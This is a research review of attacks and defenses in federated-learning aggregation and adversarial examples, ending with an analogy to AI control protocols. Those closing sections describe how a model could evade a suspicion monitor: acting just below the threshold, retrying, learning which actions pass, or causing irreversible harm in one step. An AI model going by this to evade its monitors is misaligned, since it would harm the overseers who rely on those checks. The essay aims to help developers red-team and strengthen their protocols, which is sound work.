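Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, applied similar scrutiny to backdoors. They first looked at which aggregation rules operators use. All 14 federated learning platforms they list offer plain averaging, and only three offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan, so they tested backdoors against averaging with no defense.

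Earlier backdoor studies often let the attacker take part in every round or on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 10 of 100 simulated workers in each round. To have at least four malicious workers in almost every round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100. Chen and colleagues allowed between 1 and 10 malicious workers, who could not see honest updates or inflate their own. The workers also differed in their data, computing speed and network connections, so some updates never reached the server.

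A backdoor can work in one round and fade in the next, so a single measurement at the end may be misleading. Chen and colleagues averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last 10 percent of rounds. They also recorded how much that rate varied and how accurate the model remained on ordinary inputs.

Under idealized conditions, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the six datasets. Under practical conditions, the results varied much more. On hospital records from Texas, the rare-input attack by Wang and colleagues still worked consistently, but three other attacks had little success. On shopping records, one attack did well at a particular share of malicious workers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Adding malicious workers did not always make an attack stronger.

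On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, however, several backdoors still succeeded at high rates. The practical setting also favored the attacker in one respect, because even its lowest share, 1 percent, is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. These experiments did not test the backdoors at 0.1 percent.

### No rule wins everywhere

Comparing defenses properly requires running them on the same data against the same attacks. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023), an early comparison, tested eight rules against five attacks. None of the rules worked in every case, and with heterogeneous data some failed even when every worker was honest. Clipped-Clustering, which Li and colleagues proposed, did best in most tests with identically distributed data, but it was among the defenses that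 gave almost no protection against the later XFED attack.

Li and colleagues had every worker take part in every round, because random sampling can break the assumption of an honest majority. If 20 of 100 workers are malicious and the server samples 10, at least half of the sample is malicious in about 2.5 percent of rounds. Sampling can therefore make a robust rule vulnerable when attackers are common, though it protects a large system with very few attackers.

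Zhang and colleagues tested norm clipping in a much larger benchmark, with 15 attacks and 17 defenses in 2,040 combinations. The table shows selected averages in percent. The first two columns give accuracy under eight attacks that forge updates, so higher is better. The last column gives the success rate of the attacks that poison data, so lower is better.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
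|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |

No defense won in every setting. FLTrust came closest, but it needs trusted data, and this benchmark drew that data from the same distribution as the workers' data. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust came first in two of the four combinations of training method and heterogeneity, and DnC came first in the other two. In one that FLTrust won, with heterogeneous data and one gradient per round, DnC reached 52.3 percent accuracy, barely above the 51.1 percent for plain averaging. More than half of the data-poisoning attacks on MNIST also succeeded against DnC.

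Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan were all less accurate than plain averaging on MNIST when workers forged updates. But Krum and Bulyan were among the better defenses against poisoned data, so a ranking based on one type of attack would mislead an operator worried about the other.

The ranking also depends on how well the testers tuned the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the small-shift attack reduced average accuracy only from 71.2 to 70.1 percent, while random noise reduced it to 50.3. Baruch and colleagues had done far more damage on the same dataset with a shift size they chose by hand. Zhang and colleagues used the original formula, which they say gave too small a value. A defense that is weak against small shifts would therefore have lost little accuracy in this benchmark.

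In a real system, the server also does not know which attack to expect or how many workers are malicious. Trimmed mean, for example, needs that number to decide how many values to drop, and testers usually supply the correct one. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) withheld this information in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* and let attackers split into groups or change methods between rounds. None of the existing defenses they tested was reliably robust. They then built a server that chooses among several rules during training, which did better on average and in the worst cases. They also presented a new attack that did 5 to 15 percent more damage than earlier ones.

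### Robustness and risk

These studies address two questions that need different tests. The first is the designers' question of whether a defense withstands the worst attack its threat model allows. One successful attack within that model shows that it doesn't, however hard the attack would be to carry out. Trimmed mean's large losses on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the workers malicious therefore count against it, even if nobody could ever take control of 20 percent of the world's phones.

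An operator needs to know whether a particular system is at risk. That depends on who would want to attack it, how many workers they could control, how often the server would select those workers, and whether anyone would notice the damage in time to undo it. For Gboard, the results at 0.01 percent are more informative than those at 20 percent. But they do not support the original claims for trimmed mean, because attacks were too rare at that level to test whether it can stop them.

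An estimate of risk also goes out of date sooner than a worst-case result. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that an attacker could gain many devices at once by compromising a popular app or a software component shared by many apps. In a small system, estimating the risk and finding the worst case are almost the same question. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital makes up 10 percent of the workers and takes part in every round.

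## Defenses whose guarantees have held

Some defenses have guarantees that cover every attack their threat model allows, including attacks nobody has invented yet. These guarantees vary widely. One ensures that the model is identical to the one the server would have trained without an attacker, while others only limit the error of each aggregated update.

### Proving a limit for all attacks

Testing a defense against a list of attacks can miss a more damaging attack that isn't on the list. A guarantee means that the error stays below some limit for every set of updates that *f* malicious workers could send. It requires a proof because nobody can test every set.

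*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short proof that any malicious value that survives trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Suppose a malicious value is larger than every honest one. Only other malicious values can be above it, so it is among the *f* highest values, which the server drops. The same argument applies at the low end, and it holds however the attacker chose the value. The small-shift attack stays inside the honest range, so this guarantee does not rule it out.

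Another approach is to identify the worst possible attack and prove a limit for that one. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, do this for a method in which workers send only a plus or minus sign for each parameter and the server follows the majority. The most harmful thing a malicious worker can do is vote against the true gradient's sign. If an honest worker gets the sign right with probability *p*, the correct sign wins on average as long as the malicious share is below

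1 − 1/(2p).

This limit is 44 percent for p = 0.9 but only 17 percent for p = 0.6. Near a minimum, honest workers' signs become almost random, so the limit approaches zero. The convergence proof also assumes that the noise is symmetric with a single peak, and that each worker's batch contains as many examples as there are rounds of training.

### Computing every gradient several times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has several workers compute the same gradient, so the server can find wrong answers by comparing copies. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. The paper assumes that attackers have unlimited computing power, the entire dataset and full knowledge of the defense.

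Suppose six workers process two batches of data, and one worker is malicious. The server gives the first batch to workers 1, 2 and 3, and the second to workers 4, 5 and 6. Workers 1 and 2 report (1.0, 2.0), but worker 3 reports (1.1, 2.1). The server takes a majority vote and keeps (1.0, 2.0). Workers 4, 5 and 6 all report (1.2, 1.8). The server adds the two winning answers and gets (2.2, 3.8), the same total it would get without an attacker. Worker 3's small shift fails because honest workers given the same batch report exactly the same answer, so the shift can't pass as normal variation.

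To tolerate *s* malicious workers, the server needs 2*s* + 1 copies of every gradient, since all *s* might be in the same group. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can always recover the exact sum with fewer. With only 2*s* copies, the malicious workers could agree on a false answer and tie the vote. A second version of DRACO assigns workers overlapping sets of gradients, and each worker sends one weighted combination of its set. The server solves equations to locate the false messages. This version needs just as many copies.

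The table shows the time per round in seconds, which is the sum of the reported times for computing, sending, encoding and decoding. Five of the 45 workers are malicious, so each gradient needs 11 copies. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Network | Plain averaging | DRACO, majority vote | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 68 | 254 |
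| VGG-19 | 7 | 19 | 87 |
| AlexNet | 26 | 46 | 303 |

On ResNet-152, the time spent computing gradients rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds. A whole round took just over twice as long, because sending updates took most of the time even without a defense. With a faster network connection, the extra computation would slow each round by a much larger factor. The geometric median's times depend on a slow exact calculation, which approximations such as RFA avoid.

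The experiments used crude attacks, such as sending the reversed gradient multiplied by 100. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 model trained with the geometric median never reached 90 percent accuracy, but one trained with DRACO did. A stronger attack might have hurt the median more, but it could not have changed DRACO's result. The researchers also chose new malicious workers at random in every round, which breaks the assumptions of defenses that rely on workers' past behavior but does not affect DRACO.

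*Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023) and *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024) later reduced the number of copies to *s* + 1 by having the server compute a few gradients itself. At least one copy then comes from an honest worker, so any false answer causes a disagreement. The server settles each disagreement by repeating the disputed calculation. Each repetition exposes at least one malicious worker, so *s* repetitions are enough. With five malicious workers, this takes six copies instead of 11.

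DRACO suits a data center better than federated learning, because several workers must receive the same data. It also doesn't protect against bad data. If an attacker has planted mislabeled images in the dataset, honest workers will compute the same harmful gradient from them, and it will win the vote.

### The robustness coefficient

When workers keep their data private, their updates differ, and the server can only estimate the honest mean. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how good a rule's estimate is with a robustness coefficient, κ. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for every possible list of updates and every group S of n − f of them,

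‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over the updates in S).

As in the resilience condition used with momentum, x̄_S is the mean of group S, and the honest workers are one of the groups. The rule's squared error is therefore at most κ times the variance of the honest updates.

In the first five-worker example, the values for one parameter were −9, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.02. Trimmed mean returns 0.93, a squared error of about 0.0044, or 0.22 times the variance. The coefficient has to cover the worst possible list of values, and Allouah and colleagues prove that 2.67 is enough for trimmed mean with five workers. Plain averaging has no finite coefficient, because one malicious worker can make its error arbitrarily large.

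The coefficient determines how well training can go. If every honest worker computes its gradient on all its data, the server can find a model at which the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T.

T is the number of rounds, and L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. G² measures heterogeneity as an upper limit on the variance of the honest workers' gradients, for any model the server might send out. Only the second term shrinks as training continues.

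For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays above a fixed value no matter how small the fraction of malicious workers is. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1 and 50 send 1. Their mean is 0, but one malicious worker that sends 1 moves the median to 1.

### Nearest-neighbor mixing

Nearest-neighbor mixing repairs this weakness before the server applies its usual rule. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbors, counting the update itself. In the example with 101 workers, each −1 becomes 0 because its 100 nearest values are fifty −1s and fifty 1s. Each 1 becomes 0.02, so the median falls from 1 to 0.02.

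Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

If κ was bounded by a constant, the new coefficient is proportional to the malicious share when that share is small. The error after T rounds is then of the order

(f/n) · G² + 1/T,

and no algorithm can improve on the first term except by a constant factor. When workers compute gradients on random batches, a similar bound holds on average if they also use momentum.

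Because of the constant 8, the proof improves Krum's guarantee only when fewer than about 10 percent of workers are malicious. With 25 workers, 5 of them malicious, mixing raises Krum's proven coefficient from 8 to 18, which is a weaker guarantee. Mixing can also make the result itself worse. In the earlier seven-worker example, the honest values were 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two malicious workers sent 0.6. Mixing moves Krum's result from 0.6 to 0.72, closer to the honest mean of 1.0, but it moves the median's result from 0.8 to 0.72, farther from that mean.

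Experimental results were better than one would expect from the constants. The table gives the lowest MNIST accuracy, in percent, across five attacks, with 4 of 17 workers malicious and very heterogeneous data. Two of the attacks were tuned versions of the small shift and the reversed mean. Bucketing, an earlier method from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), averages randomly chosen groups of updates before applying the aggregation rule.

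| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Bucketing reduces the spread of honest updates only on average over its random groupings, so an attacker can exploit an unlucky grouping, whereas mixing reduces the spread in every round. Even so, on an easy task, attacks lowered the accuracy of a defense with an error bound of the best possible order by 19 to 28 points from the 98.0 percent reached without an attack.

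Like MultiKrum, mixing has to compare every pair of updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) criticizes the amount of computation this takes and adds that such preprocessing can lower the share of malicious workers that a rule tolerates. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) generalizes mixing and proposes a version with better theoretical guarantees.

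### A new guarantee for MultiKrum

A published κ has been proven sufficient, but a better proof may find a smaller one. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule, and they call this notion of robustness optimal. κ* equals the largest ratio of squared error to variance over all lists of updates and all groups of n − f updates.

They prove upper and lower bounds on κ* rather than calculating it exactly. The table gives these bounds for 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, with a MultiKrum that averages the 90 updates with the lowest scores.

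| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| MultiKrum | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |

The upper limit for MultiKrum stays near 1 even when malicious workers are extremely rare, but a small change to the proof fixes this. This version of MultiKrum leaves out at most *f* honest updates. The honest updates' deviations from their mean add up to zero, so the deviations of the honest updates it keeps must balance those of the few it leaves out. Using this fact in the proof lowers the limit from 2.6 to about 0.9 and makes it shrink in proportion to the share of malicious workers.

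The new theorem also covers Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack, which had defeated MultiKrum, but the two results are compatible. In the example with a million parameters, the noise in an honest update has a length of 10, so a coefficient of 2.6 allows MultiKrum's result to be about 16 away from the honest mean. If the gradient is shorter than that, the server may step in the wrong direction.

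Krum was originally guaranteed to give a useful direction, but only when noise was very low. The new guarantee is weaker but holds at any noise level. An operator can still use it, because anything that brings honest updates closer together, such as larger batches, also limits the damage from every possible attack. The exact κ* of the median, the geometric median and trimmed mean is still an open problem.

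### Errors that no rule can remove

No aggregation rule can guarantee a limit on its error once half the participants may be malicious. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and up to five may be malicious. Five send 0 for some parameter and five send 1,000. The server can't tell which group is honest, so the right answer could be either 0 or 1,000. Any answer it chooses is wrong by at least 500 in one of the two cases, and the attacker can make the gap as wide as it likes.

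A smaller malicious group still leaves some error. Suppose at most three of the ten hospitals are malicious, and seven send 0 while three send 1. If the seven are the honest ones, the right answer is 0. But the three that sent 1 may be honest hospitals with unusual patients, and three of the seven that sent 0 may be malicious hospitals copying the common answer. The honest hospitals are then three that sent 1 and four that sent 0, so their mean is 3/7, or about 0.43.

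In the first case the honest hospitals agree perfectly, so a rule with a finite κ can make no error and must return 0. In the second case that output has a squared error of 9/49 and the honest variance is 12/49, so κ must be at least 0.75. The same calculation for *n* workers gives a minimum κ of f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

More rounds don't help if the hospitals' patients really differ. Momentum averages out the noise from random batches, but a children's hospital will keep sending different updates from the others. The bucketing paper describes an attack that exploits this, in which all the malicious workers copy one honest worker. Every update the server receives is then genuine, but the copied worker's data get too much weight. The attack hurt robust rules only when workers' data differed.

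Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that heterogeneity can also lower the limit of one half. They allow the variance of honest gradients to be as large as

G² + B² · ‖honest gradient‖²,

where B measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model gets farther from a good solution. No algorithm can then give a guarantee unless the malicious share is below

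1/(2 + B²).

For B = 1 the limit is a third. Below the limit, the remaining loss can still be at least

G² / (8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

The proof again uses groups that the server cannot tell apart. For example, three hospitals' data might strongly favor model A, three might strongly favor model B, and four might fit both about equally well. The honest hospitals' best model is B if the first three are malicious, and close to A if the second three are. The other four are honest in both cases, but their data don't favor either model strongly enough to show which group is malicious.

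In an experiment on MNIST, each worker had images of only one digit. Even with mixing, Krum, the median, the geometric median and trimmed mean all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious, although the attack only reversed the signs of the updates. This fits a limit below one half, but Allouah and colleagues could estimate G and B only roughly.

An exact solution is possible if honest workers' data overlap enough. The necessary condition, described in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), is that any n − 2f honest workers would arrive at the same best model as all the honest workers together. DRACO creates this overlap by giving copies of the same data to several workers. When workers collect their data separately, noise makes the condition hard to meet.

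### What a deployer can check

A deployer can inspect the server's code to confirm that it applies the rule correctly, and can count the workers in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring that count, because Krum's minimum of 2f + 3 workers applies to each round separately. With DRACO, the deployer can also verify that every batch goes to enough workers and that honest machines return identical results. Different hardware may round the same calculation differently, which would break the vote.

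The spread of honest updates is harder to establish because the server cannot measure it during training without knowing which workers are honest. A deployer can measure G in a trial with trusted workers, but must then assume that the other workers' data are similar.

The deployer cannot determine the number of malicious workers from the updates, so they have to assume one. Contracts and identity checks can make a low number plausible, but assuming a much higher number to be safe weakens the guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule built to tolerate f̂ malicious workers, when only *f* of the *n* workers are malicious, has a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 25 workers, 5 of them malicious, preparing for 10 instead of 5 raises the smallest possible coefficient from 0.33 to 1. If the deployer prepares for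 5 and there are 6, perhaps because one attacker registered under several names, the guarantee no longer applies.

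## Why the defenses failed, and how far a control protocol resembles them

Most of the broken defenses failed for more than one reason. Three of the causes in the table weakened the defense itself, while static tests and poor metrics only kept designers from noticing the weakness.

| Cause | Effect | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee covered the wrong quantity | Weakened the defense | Median (distance from the gradient, when direction mattered); Krum under the one-coordinate shift (total distance, when the change to each parameter mattered); trimmed mean and Bulyan (error in one round, when the total over many rounds mattered) |
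| Ordinary conditions broke an assumption | Weakened the defense | Krum (honest updates were too noisy); DnC (workers' handwriting differed too much) |
| A repair brought a new assumption | Weakened the defense | Bulyan (errors within the honest spread do little harm); centered clipping (the previous result is a safe center); FLDetector (malicious workers are inconsistent over time) |
| The tests used static attacks | Hid the weakness | Krum, MultiKrum, median, trimmed mean, centered clipping |
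| The metric hid rare harm | Hid the weakness | Norm clipping with backdoors on rare inputs; Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan with backdoors on MNIST |

As early as 2018, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* pointed out that robust aggregation rules need all workers' data to come from the same source, even though federated learning is meant for workers with different data. In its experiments, a word-prediction model trained with a median-based rule lost a good deal of accuracy with no attacker present.

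*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) shows how overall performance can be a misleading metric. One of ten workers was malicious, and Krum selected its update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model made the error the attacker wanted but still performed well overall, because the attacker had also trained its updates on the ordinary task.

Some cases fit the table badly. The clipping test by Sun and colleagues left out attackers who target rare inputs, though it used neither a static attack nor a naive metric. DnC's designers tried an adaptive attack, so it does not belong among the static tests either. The table has no row for FLTrust. PoisonedFL defeated it with small pushes that added up over many rounds, a failure most like that of trimmed mean.

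Karimireddy and colleagues blame part of the confusion on the field's "wildly disparate assumptions", which prevent results from being compared and can hide causes of failure. A designer may also fix one cause and leave the others in place, as Bulyan's designers did when they stopped the one-coordinate shift.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

Defenses of image classifiers against adversarial examples have a similar history. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the range from black to white. The attacker calculates how the classifier's loss would change with each pixel and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

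In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The defenses' designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but offered no proofs. Seven mainly deprived the attacker of useful gradients, which made the standard attack fail without making the classifier robust.

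Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-step scale. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate slopes, and kept the real encoding when they ran the classifier. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, and had reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced it to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept about 50 percent, so adding the encoding made the classifier easier to attack. Krum, Bulyan and trimmed mean likewise did worse than plain averaging under the small-shift attack.

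Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 newer defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). By then, adaptive testing had become normal.

| Study | Defenses examined | Result | Defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | attacks evaded all 10 | close to none |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | attacks broke 6 fully and 1 partly; 2 held | one third |
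| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | attacks broke all 13 | nearly all |

These counts don't show how often defenses fail across the whole field. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, and they counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell well below the published figure, even if it stayed above zero. The results are solid, since the designers of 12 of the 13 defenses confirmed them.

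The last column of the table is the most troubling for anyone who hopes that adaptive testing is enough. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defense, without rethinking it for their own. Others had built a new but flawed attack. One defense gave each class of image its own detector, which rejected pictures that did not seem to belong to the class. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to hold, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' attack was designed to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, when it needed to fool only the detector for the class the classifier had chosen. A corrected attack reduced accuracy from 30 to 11 percent.

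Tramèr and colleagues also offer an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Krum is an example, because it discards every long reversed gradient but accepts a short one.

Standard tools and checklists only partly solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that partial automation is possible, using a tool that builds attacks from parts of earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defended models, the tool found 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than the best existing tool, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. Such a search could still fail against a defense that takes an entirely new idea to break.

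Athalye and colleagues had also listed five warning signs of useless slopes, such as an attack that does no better when the attacker may change the image more. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write that researchers nevertheless began to treat a clean result as proof, and argue that the five signs cannot support a conclusive test.

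As with aggregation, a few approaches survived. The two defenses that held up in 2018 both used adversarial training, though the claimed accuracy of one was only 16 percent under attack. Athalye and colleagues left two defenses with proofs out of their count. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust in tests, but the method works poorly on large models and its robustness does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Provable defenses usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

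Attackers have also bypassed the proofs without disproving them, as they did with Krum's. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack on certified classifiers, which issue a guarantee along with each label. The attack makes changes that are large when measured pixel by pixel but look natural, such as smooth shifts in color. The theorem remains true, but it covers only changes that are small by the pixel measure, not all changes that look natural.

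The pattern therefore also occurs outside aggregation. Both fields judge a defense by attacks that its own designers chose, although their mathematics differs and uninformative gradients play little part in attacks on a median or a trimmed mean.

### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 survey by Khan and colleagues still found naive attacks in many aggregation papers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) makes the same criticism of the attacks used to test image classifiers. Methods for comparing these attacks are often also flawed, so a classifier may appear robust because the attack program was poor.

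Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that the move to large language models has made matters worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and anyone can count wrong labels. With language models, researchers have to decide whether text is harmful, and they often leave that decision to another model. If the defense filters text in much the same way as that judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test.

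Rando and colleagues include the opposing view that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

### Where a control protocol is similar

A control protocol also uses a fixed procedure to separate acceptable from harmful behavior. A monitor that scores every action for suspicion and blocks those above a threshold has the same basic design as a rule that discards updates far from the others. In both cases, the attacker wants the most harmful action or update that the procedure will still accept.

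Honest behavior varies in both settings, which limits how strict the procedure can be. Suppose reviewers have time to check 2 percent of a model's actions, and 2 percent of its honest actions score above 70 out of 100 for suspicion. A threshold much lower than 70 would flag more harmless actions than reviewers could check, but a threshold of 70 lets through a harmful action that scores 65. The small-shift attack also stayed within the range of honest variation, which Baruch and colleagues found was wider on harder tasks. A monitor could probably tell harmful actions from honest ones more easily for a model that fills in standard forms than for one that writes research software, where unusual actions are common.

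The attacker may know the procedure, as the designers of aggregation rules assumed. It is hard to predict from aggregation how much this knowledge would help a model. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments, knowing the procedure added almost nothing to attacks on the median but more than doubled the damage to AFA. A model that starts without this knowledge could learn about the procedure by observing which actions get through, as PoisonedFL learned from the global model.

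### Where it differs

A robust aggregation rule that uses only the updates evaluates each one by comparing it with the others, so it can't guarantee anything without an honest majority. A control protocol is in a weaker position because it may oversee only one capable model. Running ten copies of that model and taking a vote does not create an honest majority, because all ten may have the same goal.

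A protocol can use an outside reference instead, such as a weaker model the developers trust. This resembles FLTrust, which does not need an honest majority if its clean data are representative. The trusted model may be a poor reference for work it could not do itself, much as a server's small dataset is a poor reference for workers whose data differ from it.

An aggregation rule is a formula, so a tester can run it on any set of forged updates, measure the error and search for updates that increase it. For trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues even proved that their attack was the best solution to the problem they had set. Nobody can calculate the most damaging thing a language model could do under a control protocol. The red team has to use instructions or training to get the model to attack as well as it can, and an attack may fail only because the team did not bring out the model's full ability.

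Rando and colleagues describe this change for language models in general. Human experts often found the best attacks on language models, whereas automated searches had found stronger attacks than people did on image classifiers. Automated search is harder with text because there is no smooth gradient to follow and the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited.

This makes a good test result weaker evidence for a protocol than for an aggregation rule. It also makes the attacker's task harder, since the model cannot calculate its best attack either, unless it can run a copy of the monitor. The first effect seems more important for developers deciding whether to rely on a test. A later model may be a better attacker than the one they tested, whereas a formula's worst case does not change. Even with a formula to work from, DnC's designers missed a stronger attack.

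Most attacks on aggregation need many rounds, because the server takes small steps and honest workers keep pulling the model back. Some need only one, such as sending an enormous update to a server that averages updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* also notes that federated learning performs well partly because a single update can change the model a great deal. But the operator can usually return to a saved copy, whereas an AI model with access to a company's systems might do irreversible damage in one action, for instance by sending out secret data.

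Whether this difference matters depends on what the developers do after catching a harmful action. Suppose a protocol has an independent 99 percent chance of catching each harmful action, and one missed action is enough to do the damage. If the developers only block the actions they catch, a model that tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If they shut the model down the first time they catch it, its chance is 1 percent, because it has to succeed on its first attempt.

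Attacks that need many actions are much easier to stop this way than attacks that need only one. If the damage takes ten actions and all of them must go unnoticed, a check that catches each one only half the time would miss the whole series about once in a thousand tries. This calculation assumes that the check's misses are independent. A model that has found a type of action the monitor always misses can repeat it indefinitely, just as the small shift got past trimmed mean in every round.

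Human review and shutdown are the clearest advantage a control protocol has over an aggregation rule. People can read a model's code and messages, question it, test a proposed change before allowing it, and stop the system while they investigate. With an aggregation rule, nobody can tell that a million numbers from a phone are malicious by looking at them.

The advantage has limits. Reviewers see only what the monitor sends them, unless they also check a random sample. They may also misjudge what they see. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts have trouble telling whether a technical answer is really dangerous. False alarms reduce the amount of useful work done, so developers have a reason to set the threshold high. An attacker who expects a shutdown has a reason to avoid visible damage, which is why Baruch and colleagues turned to backdoors.

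### The case against using the analogy

A skeptic can fairly say that none of the technical results carry over. Robust-aggregation theorems concern averages, distances and the spread of honest updates, and a control protocol for one model has no equivalent of a 20 percent share of malicious workers. We can't calculate the chance that a monitor will miss a harmful action from the accuracy Krum lost on CIFAR-10.

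The broken defenses also mostly had to work alone. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the 13 defenses they broke. A company can combine several monitors with access limits and human review, and may need only to make harm unlikely. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defenses have protected users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for anyone to test properly.

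The published record probably also exaggerates how often defenses fail, because a paper that breaks a well-known defense attracts more attention than one that tries and fails. The advice that survives these objections is to test against an attacker who knows the system, which is just Kerckhoffs's principle.

The skeptic is right that the numbers and theorems don't carry over to control protocols. Developers cannot estimate a protocol's risk from the failures of robust aggregation, and they should not expect a protocol to fail merely because Krum did. But the causes of those failures can carry over, because none of them depends on averaging updates. A monitor can have an excellent average detection rate and still miss the one kind of action that matters. A team can also design an attack against its own protocol and aim it at the wrong part. General advice to assume an informed attacker would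 not have prevented this second mistake, since nearly all the designers in the 2020 study had tried to follow it.

The analogy may even be too reassuring in one respect, because a control protocol could go unbroken for years if few people outside the company try to break it. Researchers discovered the failures in both fields because published defenses took few resources to attack. Anyone could run Krum on a small network, and outsiders broke more than 50 published defenses of machine-learning models, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). That paper predicts far fewer such attempts on language models, because the models are expensive to run and good attacks take a lot of time.

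## Testing a control protocol against a model that knows it

Because few outsiders can attack a company's control protocol, its developers have to arrange the attacks themselves. The history of robust aggregation suggests eight steps:

1. State the exact safety claim and the harm to measure. The median's designers proved a limit on distance from the gradient, but training depended on direction.
2. List the assumptions and check them on ordinary behavior. In 394 of 400 runs, the honest updates never met Krum's noise condition.
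3. Set several levels of attacker knowledge and report a result for each. Knowing the rule added almost nothing to attacks on the median but more than doubled the damage to AFA.
4. Run the same attacks without the protocol. A comparison with plain averaging revealed that Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan had made the small-shift attack more damaging.
5. Fix the protocol, then have a separate red team design attacks on it. The designers of Divide-and-Conquer tried an adaptive attack of their own and missed the stronger decoy attack.
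6. Report the worst result and the effort spent on it. The backdoor on Southwest planes failed against Krum at one setting and succeeded after more tuning.
7. Measure the cost to honest work. Krum reached only 46.9 percent accuracy with no attacker present, on data where averaging reached 86.6 percent.
8. Repeat all of this after a repair. Bulyan stopped the one-coordinate shift that had defeated Krum, then fell to a small shift on every coordinate.

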